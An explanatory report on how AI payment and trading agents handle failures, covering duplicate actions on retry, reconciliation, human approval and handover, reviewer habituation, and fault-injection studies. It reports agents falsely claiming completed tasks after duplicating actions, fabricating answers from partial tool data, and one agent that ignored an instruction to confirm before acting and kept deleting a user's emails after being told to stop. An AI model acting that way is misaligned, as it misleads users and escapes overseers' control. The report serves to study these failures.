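When a reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Better models helped somewhat in this case, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra duplicating the action in 25% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. When the network delivered a single request twice, the duplication rate was 74%, because the agent received an ordinary success message and saw no sign of a problem.

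A misleading check led to more duplicates than no check. The duplicate rate was 28% to 31% for actions the agents could look up, but 13% for actions they had no way to verify, since without a lookup the strongest models usually asked a simulated operator. The agents' reports were also unreliable. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent said it had completed the task.

Li then let every action accept a key and changed nothing else. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries of requests that were still in progress, and none of those retries produced a duplicate. In 56 other retries, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of those retries produced a duplicate. Agents made up a new key in two cases and duplicated the action in both.

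When software beneath the model retried actions automatically and without keys, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. This was because the software had already repeated the action before the model saw an error. Retrying with the growing delays described earlier is therefore suitable for queries and for payments with a key, but not for other payments.

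Li's rates don't predict how often a bank's agent would pay twice, because nearly every run contained a deliberate fault. Each task also told the agent to act exactly once, which probably made it more careful. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could resolve. The comparison between runs with and without keys is more informative, because the tasks and faults were the same in both.

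In tasks that included recording an invoice, Mansoor and colleagues also found fewer duplicates when software waited, checked the outcome and retried with a key. But they had instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the result shows an improvement over deliberately poor practice.

Even an agent that has the right key may not use it. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key after a timeout and added a second, invalid one to the prompt. When the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in only 10, used the wrong key in 11 and left the other 19 unresolved. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The tasks involved software development,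 not payments, but a payment agent's log could easily contain another order's key.

An agent can duplicate a transaction even when no system has failed. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a $15.50 checkout correctly. When the simulated customer pressed for details that the tools had not returned, the agent wrongly said that it had made up its earlier answer and ran the whole checkout again. A record showing that the customer had already paid for the order would have caught the duplicate, but a retry rule would not, because the agent was not retrying a failed call.

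The cause can be ordinary, as in a case from live operation that *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes. On 1 May 2026, an outside system triggered an agent service to rebalance holdings. The run started, but a server between the two returned an error, and eight seconds later the outside system sent the same request again. That day, the developers changed the service so that it stores recent requests for 30 seconds and gives any repeat in that time the original answer, though it would not catch a repeat that came a minute later.

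### Undoing and reconciling

If a duplicate gets through, the company needs a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the completed one, such as a refund. This rarely restores the original position completely, and Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The company is short of the $240,000 until the 60 suppliers return it. The trading agent with the half-built hedge could sell the shares, but perhaps for less than it paid. The compensating action can also time out, so it needs its own key.

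Before restarting the agent, the company should reconcile its records by comparing the agent's list of orders with the bank's. This sorts the orders into paid, unpaid and unknown, and the agent may resume with the unpaid ones. DORA requires checks and reconciliations when a firm recovers from an incident (Springlex, *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods*, 2022).

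An order's outcome must be treated as unknown until there is proof. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proposes a design in which the system holds a reservation for the action until it has a receipt or proof that the attempt ended without effect. A timeout is not enough to release the reservation. Reconciling too early can also mislead, because records update at different speeds. In an example from *FinalityBench*, Sharma's (2026) simulation of a merchant's payment systems, a customer's payment settles 300 seconds into the case but reaches the bank feed only at 360 seconds. Someone who compared the records in between would think the money had not arrived.

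### Who decides what still works

Reduced service depends on correctly diagnosing which systems have failed. Suppose the bank interface fails and the payment agent switches to preparing drafts from the ledger. If the same fault stopped the ledger from updating an hour ago, the agent will draft payments for invoices that staff have since paid. A company that stops everything avoids this mistake without having to know which systems are affected. The risk is greatest if the agent makes the diagnosis itself, because it may not notice a fault that produces no error.

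But the agent doesn't have to make it. Fixed code can test each function's requirements and turn off any function whose test fails or gives no answer. For the payment agent, the tests might look like this:

| Function | What fixed code checks |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about past payments | The latest ledger entry is recent, and the answer shows its time |
| Draft new payments | The ledger is current, and the invoice has all its pages |
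| Send new payments | The balance is current, and the bank correctly reports a known test payment |
| Retry a timed-out payment | The original key is on file and the bank still keeps it |

Some evidence supports this division of labour. Woo and colleagues built software that guesses the kind of error from its wording and passes advice to the model. This raised success on visible errors by 10 to 14 percentage points in one benchmark, and a program given the exact kind of fault did better still.

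FinalityBench compares fixed code and models more directly. A merchant must decide whether to ship goods, refund the customer or charge again while its systems give conflicting information. A simple program took no irreversible step until a status query returned a final result. On the same 86 runs, the program and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash each made exactly the right decision 93% of the time, but the program lost an average of $6.30 per case and the model lost $13.99. The sample is small, and the program had a status query that was never wrong, which few real companies have.

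Fixed tests cover only the faults that their designers thought of. A check for missing invoice pages, for example, won't catch a misread amount. Sometimes the information needed for a decision also isn't available yet. In the full set of 321 FinalityBench tasks, nearly all the program's losses came from payments whose outcome arrived after the shipping deadline. The program could keep handling other orders while it waited, but for these it had to either ship before knowing whether the payment had gone through or lose the sale.

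## The case for handing over to a person

Some decisions have to be made before the facts are known, as when a merchant must ship an order or lose the sale. Others depend on something that no system records, such as a discount that a manager agreed by telephone. People who favour handover argue that nobody can write rules for all such cases in advance, so a person has to weigh them as they come up. A clerk who doubts an invoice can ring the supplier or ask the manager. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defends this flexibility, arguing that safety specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their usual solutions would work without it.

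Supporters also want a person to be accountable for the decision, because a bank can question or dismiss a clerk but nobody can hold a language model responsible. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, told Daly that an agent should be able to identify a verified individual who authorised it to act within certain limits.

### Approval, handover and notice

A person can step in before the agent acts, when it asks for help, or after it has acted. Hsu and colleagues treat these as three levels of autonomy.

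| Arrangement | Example | What the person has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A loan agent pauses before it writes anything to the bank's systems | Judge every request on its merits, all day | Approving becomes a habit |
| Handover on request | A surveillance agent closes minor alerts but passes on any that involve a restricted share | Take over a case at short notice without having followed it | The person is away or lacks the background |
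| Notice afterwards | A fraud model blocks a card within milliseconds, under preset rules | Review the action and repair any damage | The money may be gone |

Software has to enforce the pause for approval, because an agent may ignore an instruction to wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

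### A handover, step by step

Suppose the payment agent receives an $18,400 invoice at 2 p.m. with an account number that differs from the one on file. The bank's cut-off for same-day payment is 4 p.m.

In this case, fixed code detects the mismatch and triggers the handover, but a handover can also start when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. The software then sends a clerk the case, including both account numbers, the deadline, and the status and idempotency key of any order already sent. These details should come from the company's records, because a clerk who receives only the agent's summary will repeat any mistakes in it.

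The handover is complete only when the clerk can make a sound decision. She has 15 minutes to accept the case before the software offers it to a colleague. She accepts at 2:10, then needs until 2:45 to read the file and reach the supplier on a number the company already holds. The handover therefore takes 45 minutes, which is well within the two hours available here but could be ruinous for a trading agent with a partly completed hedge.

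While it waits, the agent may pay other suppliers but not this one, and it must not treat silence as approval. If nobody answers by 4 p.m., the agent holds the payment until the next day. The company has to choose that default in advance, since delaying payroll or a margin call might be the worse outcome.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explains why people need time to take control of a process. In manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once can use only the little information at hand. She concludes that failures lasting seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She would also automate shutdown where it is simple and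 cheap. That leaves handover for problems that can wait at least several minutes and would be expensive to resolve by shutting down.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's main point is that automation takes away the practice people need to step in. Engineers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, including rare emergencies. But manual skill fades without use, and people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. After years of watching a machine, an operator may be a beginner again, yet must take over just when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

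Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but then someone has to notice when it breaks.

She also warns that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and she argues that machines "should fail obviously". This is a problem for reduced service, because a payment agent that switches smoothly to a backup feed may leave staff unaware that anything is wrong until the backup fails too. The agent should therefore tell staff when it switches.

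Bainbridge recommends regular hands-on work, even if only for a short period in each shift, and practice on simulators. A finance department could have its clerks process some invoices from start to finish without the agent. The first clerks to supervise an agent will have learned the job by doing it, but their successors may not have. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft. Clerks checking invoices have little need for fine manual control, but losing working knowledge probably matters as much for them as it does for plant operators and pilots.

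### How well people review agents' actions

Recent experiments support her doubts, though most of them concern software development or everyday office tasks.

The largest of these studies comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's programming agent, which traditionally asked users to approve commands before running them. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

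Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with that automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A finance clerk who could lose her job over a wrong payment might check more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

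The information shown to reviewers makes a large difference to their decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. In one example, a user wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

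| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

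Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from arranging them better could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused one in seven legitimate requests.

A clearer display can also give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a new design found errors in an agent's work faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

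Field data suggest that people may check AI agents' work less closely as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of its quality. A manager would struggle to spot such a change by reading the comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) suggests that the shift may be too small to show up in their wording, and half of the comments it examined had 11 words or fewer.

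### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trading error at Citigroup's London broker, Citigroup Global Markets, involved no AI but shows what can happen when warnings go to a busy person who expects to proceed. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), describe the error in their penalty notices, both titled *Final Notice* (2024).

On a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. One of the tools for preparing such a trade was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader entered the trade directly into the order system, but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for 58 million units of a share index, worth $444 billion.

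The trader then checked a field that should have shown the total value. An outside price feed was down, so the system had replaced the missing index price, $7,684.40, with −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which no trader could override, but most were soft blocks, which could all be overridden with one click. The warning about the total size of the order gave no figure because the price data were missing. The trader overrode the soft blocks without reading the whole list. A final pop-up gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

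By then, hard blocks had stopped $248 billion of orders, and later controls blocked or suspended most of the rest. The monitoring staff did not help. The team responsible for watching these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it failed to act on 284 alerts. A second team's system filtered out most of the alerts the team should have seen. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

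The trader found the mistake at 9:07 in a separate risk system, which showed a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one. By the time the trader cancelled the order at 9:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

The PRA criticised pop-ups that traders could easily click through. The FCA found that a hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013. These findings support the case for hard limits, but a person ended the selling after comparing a figure from an independent system with what it should have been. The earlier checks had relied on the trader confirming his or her own entry, partly with data from a broken feed.

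### Judging approval by what reviewers do

A firm can configure its agent to request approval for every payment and still have nobody who really checks the requests. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose classifying agents by their approval records rather than their settings. An agent counts as one whose actions a person approves only if its log shows that reviewers take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them. If reviewers consistently accept requests by reflex, the agent belongs one level higher, with agents that work alone and call for help. The firm could then no longer present the approval step as its main safeguard.

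Time, edits and rejections are ambiguous evidence of how carefully people review requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests, according to Anthropic, but most of those requests are probably safe. A slow approval may mean that the reviewer read carefully or was away. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests sat longer in the queue, while comments declined.

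Planted errors give a more direct measure. The firm occasionally inserts a wrong payment into the queue, records whether the reviewer catches it, and has software intercept it if the reviewer approves it. Twenty planted errors a month would add 4% to a queue of 500. If the pass mark were 18 out of 20, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would pass only about 4% of the time, but one who catches 90% would still fail about a third of the time. One month's result is therefore too rough to judge a reviewer by, and a firm should pool results from several months.

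Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting the machine. Planting a few errors to test reviewers is less likely to reduce their trust than planting a steady stream to keep them alert.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that an agent with no live approval but a well-tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person, and they do not assume that more human involvement is always safer.

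### Fewer, better-chosen handovers

If the payment agent sends 5,000 payments a month and escalates 10%, people have 500 to review, or about 24 a day over 21 working days. A clerk who spends seven hours a day reviewing them has 17.5 minutes for each. If she has only two hours, she has an average of five minutes for each, but difficult cases take longer. If five of them require 20-minute calls to suppliers, she has about one minute for each of the other 19.

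A full-time clerk approving all 5,000 payments would have to check 238 a day, with less than two minutes for each. This is consistent with the Bank of England's doubt that a person can check every action. Escalations also arrive in bunches. If a bank outage makes 100 payments time out in one morning and the agent escalates them all, the clerk has 124 cases that day and under three and a half minutes for each.

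Supporters of handover can accept these figures and reply that the agent should ask less often, about cases that matter more. The share of wrong payments that people stop is then

s = e × c

where e is the share of wrong payments that reach a reviewer and c is the share of those that the reviewer catches. Suppose 50 payments a month are wrong. If a clerk reviews everything but catches only 13.6% of errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, she stops about seven. If the agent escalates 60% of the wrong payments and she catches half of those, she stops 15. But if she catches 30% of errors under either arrangement, reviewing everything stops 15 and selective review only nine. Selective handover therefore works only if people review the selected cases much better.

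The evidence is mixed on whether people engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of single requests, which suggests that they do. But they may reject plans as a matter of taste, not because they have found something unsafe.

Yan found that asking people for approval less often did not help them block more of an agent's excessive actions. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people reviewed every action. Others set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who reviewed every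 action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

Those requests depended on broad categories, not on signs that a particular action was wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes matching approval to risk, so that low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed. It also recommends that agents make mistakes recoverable, which would leave people fewer errors to catch beforehand.

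A firm could test selective handover by randomly assigning clerks to review either every payment or only those the agent escalates. It would plant the same wrong payments in both streams before the agent decides what to escalate, then count the planted errors that got past the controls, including those never escalated, and the genuine payments that clerks delayed. The trial would have to run for months, because clerks' scrutiny may fade with experience, and include a simulated outage to measure how long clerks take to take over competently. It would also need good records, which many users of agents don't keep. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

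## Whether agents notice failed tools and bad data

Something must detect a fault before anyone can decide whether the agent should stop, carry on or hand over to a person. A circuit breaker responds to error codes, a position limit responds to totals, and a clerk responds to requests for help. If a balance query returns only half of the day's transactions but reports success, none of these safeguards will respond. The agent might notice the gap because it reads the data.

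Researchers measure how often agents notice failed tools and bad data through fault injection, deliberately causing failures in a system and recording how it responds. In most of these experiments, agents usually noticed when a tool reported an error but often missed it when a tool returned plausible but wrong data.

### The Carnegie Mellon experiment

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks in a test environment at Carnegie Mellon University. The environment used real files, databases and access permissions, so permission errors came from the operating system itself. In each run, one chosen tool call failed in one of nine ways. Temporary faults cleared on about half of retries, while persistent ones never cleared. Every task had another route to the right answer. Each agent ran each task three times with every fault that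 suited it, for a total of 2,100 runs with a fault.

An AI judge compared each final answer with the known right one and classed it as correct, a fabrication, or an honest failure, meaning that the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. Two other models graded a sample of the runs the same way and agreed on 94% of them.

DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5% of runs, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama in 25.9%. The type of fault made a larger difference than the model, as these results for six of the nine faults show.

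| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The partial-data fault cut rows from a result or, in some web replies, changed the size of the numbers. It fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the result had only one row, so the fabrication rate when data were actually missing was probably above 38.3%.

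The type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model about 4%, so neither predicts well whether a single run will contain fabrication.

### Accepting faulty data on first contact

In one task, an agent had to add up revenue from a table. The tool returned only half the rows, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total for all rows. The correct total was $48,750.

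The same error could lead the payment agent to overdraw the company's account. Suppose the agent calculates available cash by subtracting the day's outgoing payments from an opening balance of $60,000. The payments total $48,750, but the bank's interface returns only half the list, worth $32,000. The agent calculates that $28,000 is left, when the true figure is $11,250. It then pays an $18,400 invoice and overdraws the account by $7,150. Nobody has to approve the payment because it is below the $25,000 threshold.

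Kaynar and colleagues call this mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them and builds an answer on them. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. This counts against another possible explanation, that agents make things up under pressure after several failed attempts.

Agents that retried a failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This doesn't show that retrying makes an agent more honest, because the low-retry group includes every run with a truncated table, which never counts as a failing call.

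A follow-up experiment gives better evidence because it kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received an empty result and 16.0% when the tool refused access. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero when the tool refused access. The smaller Llama still made up answers in 33% of runs after a refusal, compared with 37% with partial data.

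### Visible errors and silent ones

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) separated noticing a fault from recovering from it. Six models carried out 24 tasks in simulated environments, including a trading interface, a file system and travel booking, for 1,920 trials in total. Some trials had no fault. In the others, a call timed out, a tool disappeared, a parameter was renamed or a tool returned a corrupted value, such as a number 20% to 60% off. A judge model that was not told about the faults then classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

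Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with a visible error and 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool call had worked properly. If they raise false alarms equally often when they miss a corrupted value, they detected only about 44% of the corrupted values.

False alarms make an agent's own report a poor trigger for a halt or a handover. Suppose a payment agent makes 5,000 balance queries a month and five return wrong data. At Kraishan's rates, it would flag three of the five, along with about 1,340 correct results. An agent with a simpler job would probably raise fewer false alarms, but even a 2% false alarm rate would produce about 100 a month, compared with three correctly flagged faults.

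Corrupted values barely changed the final state of the trials. A run with a corrupted value ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same task 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs, which can differ because the models' behaviour varies. But in many tasks the agent only read the value and passed it on to the user. Comparing ledgers would not detect a wrong figure in a client report, because the error does not change the ledger.

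This may explain why *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) found little harm from partial data. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o made bookings, handled support tickets and placed orders, and a program checked the final records. In a separate comparison of fault types, with only 80 runs for each, agents passed 78 runs with partial responses (97.5%), 79 with timeouts (98.75%) and 75 with rate limits (93.75%), where a service refuses requests that come too fast. Many of the tasks were also simple. Unlike adding up a ledger, booking a meeting at 9 a.m. can be done correctly with incomplete data.

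*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agent set-ups on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. For visible tool faults, the set-ups passed an average of between 8.6 scenarios out of ten, for timeouts, and all ten, for renamed fields. They did much worse on silent data faults, passing an average of 5.2 for contradictory sources, 5.0 for stale data, 4.6 for an answer to the wrong question and 4.2 for an empty result.

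In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five set-ups still presented that figure as current, while the other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. A payment agent could make the same mistake with a balance dated yesterday. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-fault scenarios themselves and advise treating their findings as a hypothesis.

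### Silent failures without fault injection

Commercial services also fail silently in normal operation. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to live services from 27 vendors. One service searches for people by job and company size. A search for the seniority level "vp" returned 28,417 people, while "vice_president" returned no people and no error. When the researchers wrote the company-size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range.

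Whether a bad request produced an error or failed silently depended largely on how the service documented its rules. It produced an error in all 111 cases where a machine-readable description stated the rule, for example by listing the allowed values. When the rule appeared only in ordinary prose, the service failed silently in 44 of 61 cases.

Twelve models then used services with this weakness. They detected 12% of the silent failures and repaired none. In 41% of cases they told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. Li and colleagues chose parameters that were likely to cause trouble, so these rates don't describe agents' work in general. Most of the team is affiliated with Monid, whose platform gave access to the services. But the problem could easily arise in a bank. If a compliance agent searches for payments with the status "cancelled" and the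 bank's code is "CXL", it may report that nobody cancelled a payment.

Agents that work with financial data can also retrieve information for the wrong period. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark of financial data questions, the best set-up, Claude Opus with reasoning, answered 90.8% correctly. According to the paper, 29 of the set-up's 46 errors came from asking for the wrong period. The agent had understood the question, but the tool followed date conventions that its documentation did not mention. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes a research agent that read a company's 2024 annual report although the 2025 report was in the same search results.

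Whether agents notice missing data also depends on the type of calculation. *DataClawBench* (2026) finds that agents often recognise when a specific row or field is missing. In lookups of a single item, 45.7% of the failures it classified ended with the agent giving up. Rankings and statistics rarely produce a clear "no result", since the average of half a table looks as normal as the average of the whole table. In these tasks, agents tended to commit to a number.

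### Whether larger and newer models do better

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger model handles tool faults better. It compared two versions of the same open model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in three software frameworks. A third of the 1,350 runs included faults. The mix of faults was based on nearly 15,000 failures that users and developers had reported in open-source tools for MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools.

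Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and it completed fewer of the faulty runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%). A larger model could still cope better with faults, because the estimate for the share of the score kept is uncertain enough to allow a considerable advantage or disadvantage, and the larger model encountered more faults per run (4.6 compared with 3.9).

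The experiment also provides little evidence about silent faults. Visible errors made up 71% of the faults it used and wrong content only 19%, and none of the faults truncated data. People mostly report the failures they notice, so silent faults are probably more common in practice than in this experiment.

The Carnegie Mellon results suggest that better models help modestly. The larger Llama fabricated less than the smaller one, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated just as often as the larger Llama despite giving almost twice as many correct answers. Even DeepSeek, the most honest of the four, fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

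Most of the models in these experiments were well behind the best available in late 2026. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) is the closest test of newer ones. Agents had to read files in GitLab, a platform for software projects, then create an issue, write a report and verify both. In the later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a recent Claude model completed every recoverable case the researcher observed, without needing extra advice. The much older GPT-4o mini succeeded in only 5 of 12 cases in which a request had never gone out. Newer models therefore seem much better at recovering from errors they can see. But the prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, so the agents had little data to misread.

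The evidence on the newest models is less encouraging for faults that produce no error message. In Li's experiment on duplicate writes, described earlier, even the strongest models usually missed a duplicate that the network had caused in this way.

*FINCOSMOS* (2026) tests trading-strategy work in 150 sessions, using agents built on Claude, Codex, Gemini and Kimi as well as a bare model. A simulated user was satisfied with the result in 35 sessions, but program checks found at least one serious failure in all 35. Two of the checks were so strict that almost no session passed them, but 33 of the 35 also failed more substantive checks. In 29, the agent left out the trades or prices needed to reproduce the returns, and in 15 it used data from after the cutoff date or executed trades before the signal that should have triggered them. These were the agents' own errors rather than injected faults,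 but the person receiving the work was no more able to see them.

The gap between visible and silent faults will probably carry over to a bank's payment agent. The exact percentages won't, since most of the tasks were not financial and the researchers caused far more faults than a bank would see. Even a strong model can't tell that a table of 100 rows is incomplete unless it has information that there should be 200. A stronger model may be more likely to run a separate count, but the bank can't rely on it doing so every time.

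### Instructions, reasoning and a second model

Kaynar and colleagues also tested several ways to reduce fabrication.

| Condition | Fabrication, all faults | Fabrication, partial data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, which reasons in writing | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Standard agent with an instruction to be honest | 13.7% | 40% |
| Standard agent with code checks on its answer | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Standard agent with code checks and a second model | 10.8% | 32.1% |
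| Agent without written reasoning | 25.6% | 52% |

The honesty instruction told the agent to report unavailable data and never to make up a value. It worked well when a tool refused permission, cutting fabrication from 15% to 6%, but not when data were partial. An agent that adds up half a table seems to follow the instruction, because every number it used came from a tool.

More general instructions to be careful have done no better. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was as expected. They detected 59.6% of corrupted values with the instruction and 60.6% without it.

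Advice can also make an agent give up too soon. In the main experiment of Gupta's *AgentFaultBench*, some agents received a list of unfinished steps and were told to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. GPT-4o mini succeeded 8.3 percentage points less often with this advice than with a neutral reminder. In 20 matched pairs of runs, only the agent with the advice failed, and each time it stopped because of a rate limit that lasted one or five seconds. In an earlier experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, the advice lowered success by 7.9 points.

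The position of a message can change what an agent does. Woo and colleagues compared ways of telling a model that an error was permanent and that it should stop. Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of cases when it received the ordinary error. It stopped in only 2% when software deleted the failed call and added a note to the user's earlier request, but in every case when the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it.

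Woo and colleagues also tried this last arrangement on a programming agent that had been denied access to a data service. The agent wrote a file of made-up results in 5 of 12 runs without the note, but reported the problem in every run with it. However, their software recognises a failure by its error flag or wording, so it would miss a truncated table that was returned as a success.

Written reasoning was the only remedy that clearly helped with partial data. Removing it raised the fabrication rate in those cases from 38% to 52%, though it hardly changed the overall share of correct answers. An agent that writes down its thoughts before acting can note that a result looks incomplete.

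Kraishan's results seem to contradict this. He compared three models that reason at length before answering with counterparts that do not, and the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action more often but recovered no more often. However, the two experiments measured different things. Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning from a given agent, while Kraishan compared separately trained models and counted only problems that the agent mentioned. A reasoning model could have spotted a fault and worked around it without mentioning it. Companies therefore have some reason to let an agent reason before it acts, but no good reason to assume that a "reasoning" model will report faults.

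The second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as a monitor. Once an error had appeared, it reviewed each step and could tell the agent to change course. In an early version, a model judged whether the final answer looked made up. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were right. The researchers then moved most of this check to code. The code checked whether the main figures in an answer appeared in any tool output, and it recalculated sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent had retrieved.

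Neither part of this design handles a truncated table well. The monitor acts only after an error, so it did nothing in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. The code recalculates the revenue total from the same half of the rows, gets $32,000 again and accepts the answer. A second model that reviewed every step would have more chances to flag a problem, but it would still read the same incomplete table.

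Another option is to let the agent repair the fault. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed agents to change the permissions on a file they could not open, DeepSeek's success on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. However, banks often restrict access deliberately, and a restriction that the agent can remove is no longer a hard limit.

### Checks on the data themselves

To catch missing data, the software needs a fact about the complete data that does not come from the part the agent received. In the example above, that fact could be the bank's own figure for the current balance, $11,250. Code can subtract the payments on the agent's list from the opening balance and compare the results:

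$60,000 − $32,000 = $28,000, which is $16,750 more than $11,250

The difference equals the value of the missing payments. Accountants call an independently supplied figure like this a control total. Several other checks work on the same principle.

| Check | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Row count | The database counts 200 matching payments, but the agent received 100 | Wrong values in a complete table |
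| Control total | The opening balance less payments must equal the bank's current balance | Errors that cancel each other out |
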